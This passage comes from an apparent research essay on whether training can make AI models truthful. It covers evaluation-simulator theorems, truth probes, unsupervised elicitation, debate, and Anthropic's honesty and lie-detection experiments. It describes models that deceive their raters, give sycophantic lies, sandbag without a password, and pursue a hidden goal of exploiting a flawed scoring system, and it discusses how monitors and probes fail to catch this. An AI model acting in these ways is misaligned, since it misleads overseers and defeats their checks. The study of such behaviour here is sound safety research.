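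Theorem 4.1 gives two conditions that together rule out both kinds of error. The agent's observations must always be enough to determine the answer, and the agent must be capable enough to use them. If both conditions hold, its best guesses will always be true, so its honest policies will be exactly the truthful ones.

The proof uses an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. In almost all environments of a suitable kind, the closer an agent comes to the best possible reward under changing conditions, the more accurate its model of the world must be. Let δ be a limit on how much expected reward the agent loses compared with the best policy. For a small enough δ, the proof gives

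Pr_A(the true answer, given what the agent observes) ≥ 1 − Cδ

where C is a constant that depends on the environment. Once Cδ is below ½, the agent gives the true answer a higher probability than all the alternatives combined. If C were 10, for example, a δ below 0.05 would be enough.

The condition about observations is hard to meet. Linesmen who are right 99% of the time don't meet it, and neither does a scan of a 4 mm nodule that could be cancer or a scar. But rewarding true answers encourages honesty in a much wider range of cases. Suppose an infallible evaluator gives one point for each true answer. A model that assigns a 70% probability to a tumour being malignant can expect 0.7 points for answering "malignant" and 0.3 for answering "benign", so the honest answer earns more on average. This supports the truth argument, because developers with an infallible check could encourage honesty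 without finding out what the model believes.

### When the model can learn the evaluator's mistakes

Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make *learnable mistakes*, which are cases where the most likely verdict, given what the agent observes, differs from the most likely truth. The raters' misreading of scars meets this definition, but their random slips don't. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest.

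The agent earns a reward when its answer matches the evaluator's verdict, so its best answer is always the most likely verdict. For the scar, that answer is "malignant", although the agent believes the scar is benign. An agent that answered "benign" would lose reward, so it wouldn't be robustly capable.

This is a good reason to worry about predictable errors, but training may not find the highest-reward policy that the theorem identifies. Training adjusts a single model in many small steps rather than comparing complete policies and choosing the best, and developers eventually stop it. A model could therefore remain truthful and agree with 95% of the labels without ever reaching the simulator's 97%.

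The proof also covers only the conditions in which the agent earns the training reward. A model could reproduce all 200 predictable errors by telling the truth except about one kind of scar. That model would be dishonest by the formal definition, but on new questions it could be much more reliable than one that had learned to predict the raters. Such an exception is more plausible when the raters make only one kind of mistake. If they make hundreds of kinds, predicting the raters may be simpler than learning an exception for each.

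*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) cites evidence that training a language model on mistaken human labels can also make it perform worse than it did before.

### When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training

Suppose the engineer judges every piece of code correctly during training but would make mistakes in some other conditions, such as on code with subtle bugs. If training is also *indifferent* between robustly capable agents, Theorem 5.2 implies that training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

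The proof compares two possible goals: an honest agent's goal of making the best guess about whether the code is correct, and a simulator's goal of agreeing with the engineer. Because the engineer makes no mistakes in training, the same policies are best for both goals. The simulator therefore gets the maximum reward in training, and training that doesn't favor either goal may produce it. When the engineer later misses a subtle bug, the honest agent answers "incorrect" and the simulator answers "correct".

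Friedl and colleagues call training indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. Much of their conclusion follows from the assumption that developers can't rule out any equally capable agent. The proof shows that the simulator is one of those agents even when every label is true, so checking more simple code wouldn't let the developers rule it out.

Friedl and colleagues also summarise their result more broadly, as showing that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. The theorem supports this only where such training does not favour one model over another that gives the same answers in training. But one such model can be more likely to emerge than another, because some rules may be easier to learn with a given method.

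### Certainty and likelihood

Under Theorem 5.2, developers can't be certain of getting an honest agent, but the theorem doesn't give the probability of getting a simulator. A training method that produced an honest agent 999 times out of 1,000 would be consistent with the theorem, as long as the developers couldn't rule out the remaining case.

The same reasoning applies to rules that nobody worries a model will learn. Christiano and colleagues mention a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it answers "banana". Perfect labels from earlier years can't distinguish it from an honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues set this example aside because they think realistic training methods would avoid it.

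A bad rule is therefore not likely just because it fits the training labels as well as a good one. The evaluation simulator is a more serious possibility than the banana rule because it is coherent without an arbitrary exception. It also fits the labels better than a truthful rule whenever the raters make a mistake that the model can predict. These are good reasons to take it seriously, but they don't show how often training would produce it.

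The theorems also leave aside the mismatched world models discussed earlier and assume that each question refers unambiguously to one variable. Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 further assume that the agent's answer can't change any fact that its reward depends on. That assumption could fail in a hospital if the model's answer affected a patient's treatment and the reward depended on the patient's recovery.

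### Whether simplicity could break the tie

Developers can add a penalty that makes training prefer some policies to others that fit the labels equally well. In a simple version, training minimises

number of disagreements with the labels + penalty for complexity

Suppose the complexity penalty is 100 for the truthful policy and 150 for the evaluation simulator, and training selects the policy with the lower score. With only the 300 random slips, the truthful policy scores 400 and the simulator 450, so training selects the truthful policy. Adding the 200 predictable errors raises the truthful policy's score to 600 and leaves the simulator's at 450. The truthful policy has the lower score only when there are fewer than 50 predictable errors. If the simulator were the simpler policy, training would select it even if all the labels were true.

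As described earlier, Christiano worried that the human simulator might be the simpler policy, but he and his colleagues also give an argument that the direct translator is simpler. The system has already computed where the diamond is, so a direct translator only has to express that in human terms, while the human simulator needs a model of how people reason about everything in the vault. This advantage could disappear if the system represented the vault as atoms, because the translator would then need a rule for recognising a diamond among them.

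They make the comparison more exact with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. In their example, people live in this world and see only large objects made of many cells. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, so its complexity grows in proportion to the number of cells. The complexity of the rules people use to predict how objects move grows more slowly, so for large enough objects, the human simulator could be simpler than the direct translator.

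Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work however the system reasons, so they reject a method if they find one plausible counterexample. A developer who would accept a method that usually works needs to know how common such cases are, and one counterexample doesn't show that.

Penalising computation time might work better, because the direct translator can reuse conclusions the system has already reached, while the human simulator has to work through the human's reasoning. This advantage disappears if the training questions are easy for people, since their reasoning is then quick to imitate. Christiano and colleagues find this problem less discouraging than the one with penalising complexity, because a dataset with hard enough questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.

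Developers could also test the reporter by connecting it to a different system. A direct translator should start giving nonsense answers, because it depends on how the original system represents the world, but a human simulator could continue as before if it could still read the predicted video. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* compares this to giving a Japanese recording to someone who claims to translate Chinese. Anyone who "translates" it fluently is probably making things up. But a reporter could pass this test without being a direct translator if it recognised the original system, simulated a human there and gave nonsense answers everywhere else.

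Later proposals had a similar problem. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the explanations that a person would consider consistent with the video.

### What pretraining and better labels could change

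Language models learn from a huge amount of text before any rater scores their answers, and this pretraining could also determine which rule they learn when several fit the labels equally well. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and work that found information about truth in models' internal activity without using labels. If a model already represents what is true, a little further training might be enough to make it report this.

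But pretraining also teaches a model what people believe, including their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues note that a reporter could reuse a model of human behaviour that the system learned for other purposes. Pretraining therefore makes both honest reporting and simulating people easier to learn, and only experiments can show which effect is stronger.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as if an ideal evaluator would judge the answer. Simulating an evaluator who is never wrong is the same as telling the truth. But the model has to work out what an ideal evaluator would accept after training with imperfect ones, and developers can't check whether it has done so correctly on questions beyond their own ability.

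Better labels can rule out some simulators. Suppose the raters misread the 200 scars, but the developers replace those labels with biopsy results. A model that simulates the unaided raters now disagrees with 200 more labels than a truthful one. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar approach for the vault, in which a skilled person finds ways to fool the people watching the camera and then labels those cases by what actually happened.

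These labels still can't distinguish a truthful model from one that predicts the improved evaluator. This may be a small problem with biopsies, because a model that predicts biopsy results gives a wrong answer only where the biopsy would. It could be a large problem with the vault, where the system may find tricks that even the skilled person wouldn't recognise. The harm that a model predicting its evaluator can do therefore depends on how reliable the evaluator is on the questions people ask after training.

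Christiano and colleagues also suggest training several reporters with different methods and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports interference with the camera. If each of ten reporters had an independent 50% chance of being a human simulator, there would be a 1 in 1,024 chance that all ten were. But reporters trained on the same labels might all favour the same wrong rule.

### Generalisation as a third problem

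A model *generalises* when it applies what it learned from its training examples to new cases. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows that a model can generalise badly even when its developers specified the task correctly. The model keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that happened to match the intended one in training.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, agents often missed it and went to the end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward was correctly specified, because the agent earned it if and only if it collected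 the coin. The game also recorded every success without error. But throughout training, going to the end had earned the same reward as getting the coin.

The more often the researchers placed the coin randomly in training levels, the rarer the mistake became. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that another training method can help without any rewards in the new levels. A standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the new levels, barely more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. An agent called ACE, which kept learning in those levels, went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. Training can therefore favor one goal over another that fits equally well. But the researchers could tell which goal each agent was pursuing because they could see where the coin was. An overseer who can't find a subtle bug can't check in the same way whether a model is being honest about it.

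Developers train a model on questions they can check so that they can use its answers to questions they can't, and for those answers they depend on how the model generalises. A defender of the truth argument could reply that generalisation is part of verification, because a model that had learned the wrong rule could do little harm if an overseer checked every answer before relying on it. This is correct, and a good reason to check answers whenever possible, but an engineer who could check every piece of code wouldn't need to trust the model's verdict on any of it.

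## Experiments on getting true answers that raters cannot check

Researchers can measure how often a method produces true answers only if somebody already knows the answers. For this reason, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) avoids fields where human experts struggle. All the experiments below therefore use a stand-in for the overseer's real problem, in which the researchers know the answers but withhold them from the people or the method they are testing.

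One such design, *sandwiching*, uses a model that knows more than a group of non-experts but less than a group of experts. The non-experts use the method being tested to get answers from the model, and researchers then check those answers against the experts' answers. For example, people with no medical training could question a model about surgery, and surgeons could supply the correct answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021. Bowman and colleagues tried it in 2022 and found that people who could consult a language model did better on exam questions and on questions about long texts than either the people or the model alone.

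Sandwiching scores the non-experts on whether they are right, regardless of how satisfied they are, so it treats truth as a standard separate from the rater's verdict. It can't show that a method will still work when there are no experts, because a system that has learned to predict its evaluators' judgments could do well in every sandwiching experiment and then fail.

### Looking for truth inside a model

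A language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, as it processes a sentence. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read something from those numbers. A linear probe for truth works like this:

probability that the statement is true = σ(w · h)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights that the probe learns from labelled statements, and σ converts the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers call w a *truth direction*. If a probe trained on statements people can check also worked on statements they can't, an overseer could use it even when the model's own answer was false.

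Mallen and colleagues tested this on models they had deliberately made unreliable. They trained eight small language models on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model answered correctly when the question contained the name "Alice" and made a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition dataset, for instance, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. They trained probes on questions containing "Alice" and then applied them to questions containing "Bob".

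The best probing method recovered 89% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. It recovered 75% when trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. In that harder test, the area under the ROC curve averaged 0.53 for untruthful performance and 0.87 for truthful performance, so recovering 75% of the gap corresponds to about 0.79.

On Alice's questions, the true answer was also the answer the model would give, so the labels couldn't determine which of the two a probe learned to track. The theorems about evaluation simulators concern this kind of ambiguity, and here the probes mostly tracked the truth. That is encouraging for an overseer who hopes to train on easy questions and use the result on hard ones. But the models were small, and the researchers had taught each of them the correct answers under Alice's name. A model that had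 learned to imitate its raters everywhere would have no equivalent of the Alice examples for a probe to learn from.

### Whether truth probes carry over to new subjects

Later experiments tried probes on a wider range of statements, with mixed results. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested three models with up to about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Probes carried over between three datasets of factual questions but generally failed on new kinds of task. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes carried over better in larger models, at least to negated versions of the original statements. They worked on the negated statements for none of six topics in Llama-2-7B and for all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

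*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) varied how much work it takes to decide whether a statement is true. The easiest were statements like "The city of Paris is in France." Harder ones required counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." The experiments also used sums with one, two or three operations. Most of the reported results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which processes text in 32 successive layers.

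From layer 4 onwards, a probe could separate true from false statements about single cities almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probe reversed true and false for negated statements, marking "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. It had evidently learned something other than truth, although its score on the original statements did not reveal this. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

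Counting was harder. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. A probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the activations did contain information about which statements were true. An overseer who could check only the short lists could have trained the first probe but would have had no labels to train the second.

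This is quite strong evidence that generalisation is a separate problem, because every label was correct and the two tasks used the same facts about cities. It is weaker evidence about today's leading systems. Poulis and colleagues tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and read only the activations at the final token (the last unit of text). Their harder statements were also longer, which may have made the probes less accurate.

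*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind also worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on statements like "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" could also separate true from false statements about which character carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*.

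The same probes failed almost completely on sycophantic lies, scoring about 0.55. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a note from a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. But a model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have become less sure of its first answer. Some of these "lies" could be honest changes of mind, which a lie detector should not flag.

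The probes' failure on another dataset has more to do with how lying was defined. The prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and Ying and colleagues counted *true* statements as lies because those statements went against what the user expected. An overseer who wanted truth would have given the same statements the opposite label. This is a clear example of the critics' point that labels record somebody's criteria.

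A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. So this model contains a direction that tracks all these labels, but the researchers needed labelled examples of every kind of lie to find it. They recommend training lie detectors on the most varied data possible and warn that a new kind of deception could still go undetected.

They also compared models before and after the training that turns them into chat assistants. In the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before this chat training and 0.62 after. The drop fits the worry that rewarding answers people like makes sycophantic lies harder to detect, although the comparison doesn't show which part of the chat training was responsible.

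### Training a model to agree with itself

If nobody can supply trustworthy labels, a model might be able to supply its own, because true answers should fit together better than false ones. One of the probing methods that Mallen and colleagues tested used a simple version of this idea. It looked for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, and needed labels only to tell which end of the direction meant "true". On Bob's hardest questions, it recovered 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's.

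Jiaxin Wen and colleagues developed a more ambitious method, internal coherence maximisation, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). It searches for labels that are *mutually predictable*, meaning that the model can predict each label from the others. A version for large datasets works as follows:

1. A pretrained model labels all the questions.
2. Where some of the labels contradict one another, the algorithm replaces them with the most probable consistent set.
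3. The algorithm divides the questions into groups. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the other groups, then uses that copy to relabel the group.
4. It removes any new contradictions, trains the model on the updated labels and repeats from step 3.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that this method and several others, including debate, have matched training on true labels. It explains this by treating a coherent set of answers as one to which the pretrained model assigns a high joint probability. Such a set has a short description under that model, so seeking coherence amounts to preferring simple answers.

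If this result holds up, it is evidence against the claim that every label records a rater's verdict on the item, because no rater gives a verdict here. It also somewhat supports the earlier suggestion that pretraining may already teach a model what is true.

But coherence removes some errors much better than others. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, raters made 300 random slips and misread 200 scars as cancer. A search for mutually predictable labels should correct most of the slips, because the other labels don't predict them. The misread scars all follow one pattern, so if the pretrained model had picked up the same misreading from its training text, the 200 wrong labels would predict one another very well.

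*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* tests label-free methods, and methods that learn only from easy questions, under less favourable conditions. In some of its datasets, another feature stands out more than truth. For example, if half the statements sound cheerful and half sound gloomy, labelling them by tone would also be coherent, and nothing in the method specifies which distinction the overseer wanted. Other datasets contain very unequal numbers of true and false statements, or questions that can't be answered from what the model knows.

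All the prompting and probing methods in the study did worse when another feature stood out, and some did worse with unbalanced data. They were also often overconfident about normative questions, which may have no settled answer. Combining several predictors helped against some of the distracting features but didn't remove the problem. The paper concludes that earlier tests on idealised datasets may have made such methods look better than they are. An overseer without true labels would have no way to notice the failure. This is fairly good evidence that, at least with current methods, something outside the model has to distinguish "true" from other tidy patterns.

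### Anthropic's tests of honesty training

Training a model for honesty is less demanding than training it for truth, because the model only has to report what it already believes. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compared ways of doing this in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They used five situations in which a model often lied.

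| Situation | Model | What it lied about |
|---|---|---|
| Role with a motive to lie | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Facts that it stated correctly without the role |
| User who seems to intend harm | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Multiple-choice questions that it otherwise answered correctly |
| Missing password | Sonnet 3.7 with extra training | Mathematics problems that it could solve when given the password |
| Encrypted instruction | Sonnet 3.7 with extra training | Whether it had received an instruction that it was in fact able to follow |
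| Hidden goal | Claude Haiku 3.5 with extra training | Its goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers |

The researchers didn't let any technique learn from labelled examples of these lies. The most successful technique was to train each model on unrelated conversations in which a prompt encouraged deception and the model confessed. This raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and also prompting the models to be completely honest raised it to 65%.

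For lie detection, asking a model whether a transcript of its own answers contained falsehoods gave an average area under the ROC curve of 0.82. Asking a model that had received the honesty training gave 0.88. Truth probes did worse than these simpler techniques.

Honesty training did not use the correct answers to the mathematics problems, so when it led the model to give more correct answers, the model must already have been able to find them. This supports the view that an overseer can sometimes get true answers by asking for honest ones, without first knowing what is true. The support would be stronger if the gains were more even. The best combination reached roughly 80% honesty in three of the situations. With the password missing, it recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance. In the hidden-goal case, honesty training reached 36%, compared with 10% for prompting.

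Some of the false answers may also not have been lies. To look for signs that the password model recognised its own mistakes, Wang and colleagues had it write the user's next message. The simulated user called 77% of the wrong solutions wrong, but also 40% of the correct ones. This suggests that the model was somewhat aware of its errors, though not reliably.

The researchers had created three of the five dishonest models themselves, so they knew what those three were hiding. An overseer whose model had become dishonest by accident would see more plausible confessions after the training, but wouldn't know which lies remained.

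### Seven ways of failing to seek the truth

An honest system may still be wrong because it has never questioned what it learned. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a study that builds on Wen and colleagues' method and so dates from June 2025 or later, imagines a chatbot in 1543 that has learned mainly from church texts. Asked about Copernicus, it sincerely answers that the Earth doesn't move. The study calls the missing quality *truth-seeking*, and breaks its absence into seven failings:

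- hiding conceptual confusion behind technical detail;
- avoiding conclusions that might offend;
- repeating common wisdom;
- reasoning towards what the model already believed;
- reasoning towards what the user already believes;
- giving answers that don't fit together;
- being too vague to be proved wrong.

The study found promising measures for six of these, but not for vagueness. Models were then trained to improve on one measure and tested on others. About half the time, the training was useless or harmful outside the setting it was designed for. In these tests, it never improved accuracy on forecasting questions. Across different prompts, forecasting accuracy did not correlate with accuracy at judging academic papers. Training directly on the outcomes of past events did improve forecasts of similar events.

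The truth argument is only that each question has a correct answer, and finding them all may take more than one skill. A good detective may be a poor mathematician, although both want true answers. So I think critics would be reading too much into this result if they took it as a sign that "seek the truth" doesn't name a single target for training. Still, the result is a warning to any developer who hopes that training honesty or consistency in one field will produce accuracy in another.

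The measures are another reason for caution. Some rely on a language model's judgments, and others were checked against LMArena, a ranking based on which answers users prefer. If two measures disagree, it may be because at least one of them isn't measuring truth-seeking. The paper presents the study as groundwork that shouldn't be treated as conclusive.

### People judging a model that is usually right

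In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that training a model on human feedback made its answers more convincing to people with limited time to check them, but not more often correct. This is direct evidence that a model learns to meet the rater's standard for a good answer. It also undermines the idea that persuading an audience is as good as being right, because the researchers could measure the difference. Raters with more time or better tools might have rewarded different answers.

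*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) looked at what more time and better tools can achieve. In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They knew that GPT-3.5, the model they were questioning, was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the best arguments the researchers could get from a model for each answer.

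Before talking to the model, participants were right 55% of the time. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time, but they would have done better on average by accepting the model's first answer to every question, since it was right 75% of the time. Participants who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%. The arguments didn't reliably help overall, but they did seem to help when the model was wrong.

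The second study gave people a much better chance to check the answers. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it.

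After their research, participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. A long answer can reach a false conclusion even if most of its claims are true, so someone who checks a few claims and finds support may trust the whole answer more. Ten other people did the research without AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, though with ten people this may be luck.

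Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the data behind the encouraging sandwiching result. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they didn't. That strategy can do better than either the person or the model alone, but it stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

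These experiments support the view that verification is a separate and difficult problem, because participants had a clear question with one right answer and still couldn't reliably tell when the model was wrong. Labels from such judges would partly reflect their trust in the model, and their errors are the kind that the fraction ε allows for in the debate protocol described earlier. But the models were old, the questions had only two possible answers, and experts thought many of GPT-4's suggested checks were unhelpful. In the published version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) say their results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

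### Debates in front of a weaker judge

More recent evidence on debate is more encouraging. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied models available in 2026. A strong model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In one condition the judge received only the proposer's defence. In the other it also received the assessment of a critic, a second copy of the strong model that was free to agree or disagree with the proposer.

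The researchers could check every answer automatically. They scored the judges using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

| Debater | Judge | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate, in points | How often the judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 91% |
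| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 53% |

The last column covers debates in which the judge reached the right verdict. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tested the critic's objection instead of merely summarising it.

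In one successful case, a program had to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The judge tried the supplied examples and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that with three points the total can't be less than 5, so the program wrongly accepted a total of 3. The judge worked through that case, which didn't require being able to write the program, and changed its verdict.

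In an unsuccessful case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when the input was 0. The judge wrongly replied that the program handled 0 separately, and confidently approved the program. The judge already had the information it needed, so a longer debate would probably not have helped. In the three successful pairings, removing everything after the critic's first message made almost no difference.

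This is moderately strong evidence that an overseer can verify some answers they couldn't have produced, which is what defenders of the truth argument need to show. But five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and a change in the judge's instructions reduced the gain in one of them. The judges were AI models, so people might respond to the critics differently. The researchers also didn't train a model on the improved labels, so they don't know whether debaters would learn to exploit the judge's remaining mistakes.

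Elasky and colleagues chose programming and logic because a computer can mark the answers, which it can't do for the tasks they care most about, such as judging a research proposal. Even mathematics caused trouble in their pilot debates, because models often reached the correct final answer through steps that made no sense. A critic could then refute the reasoning, but the judge would still be wrong to reject the answer.
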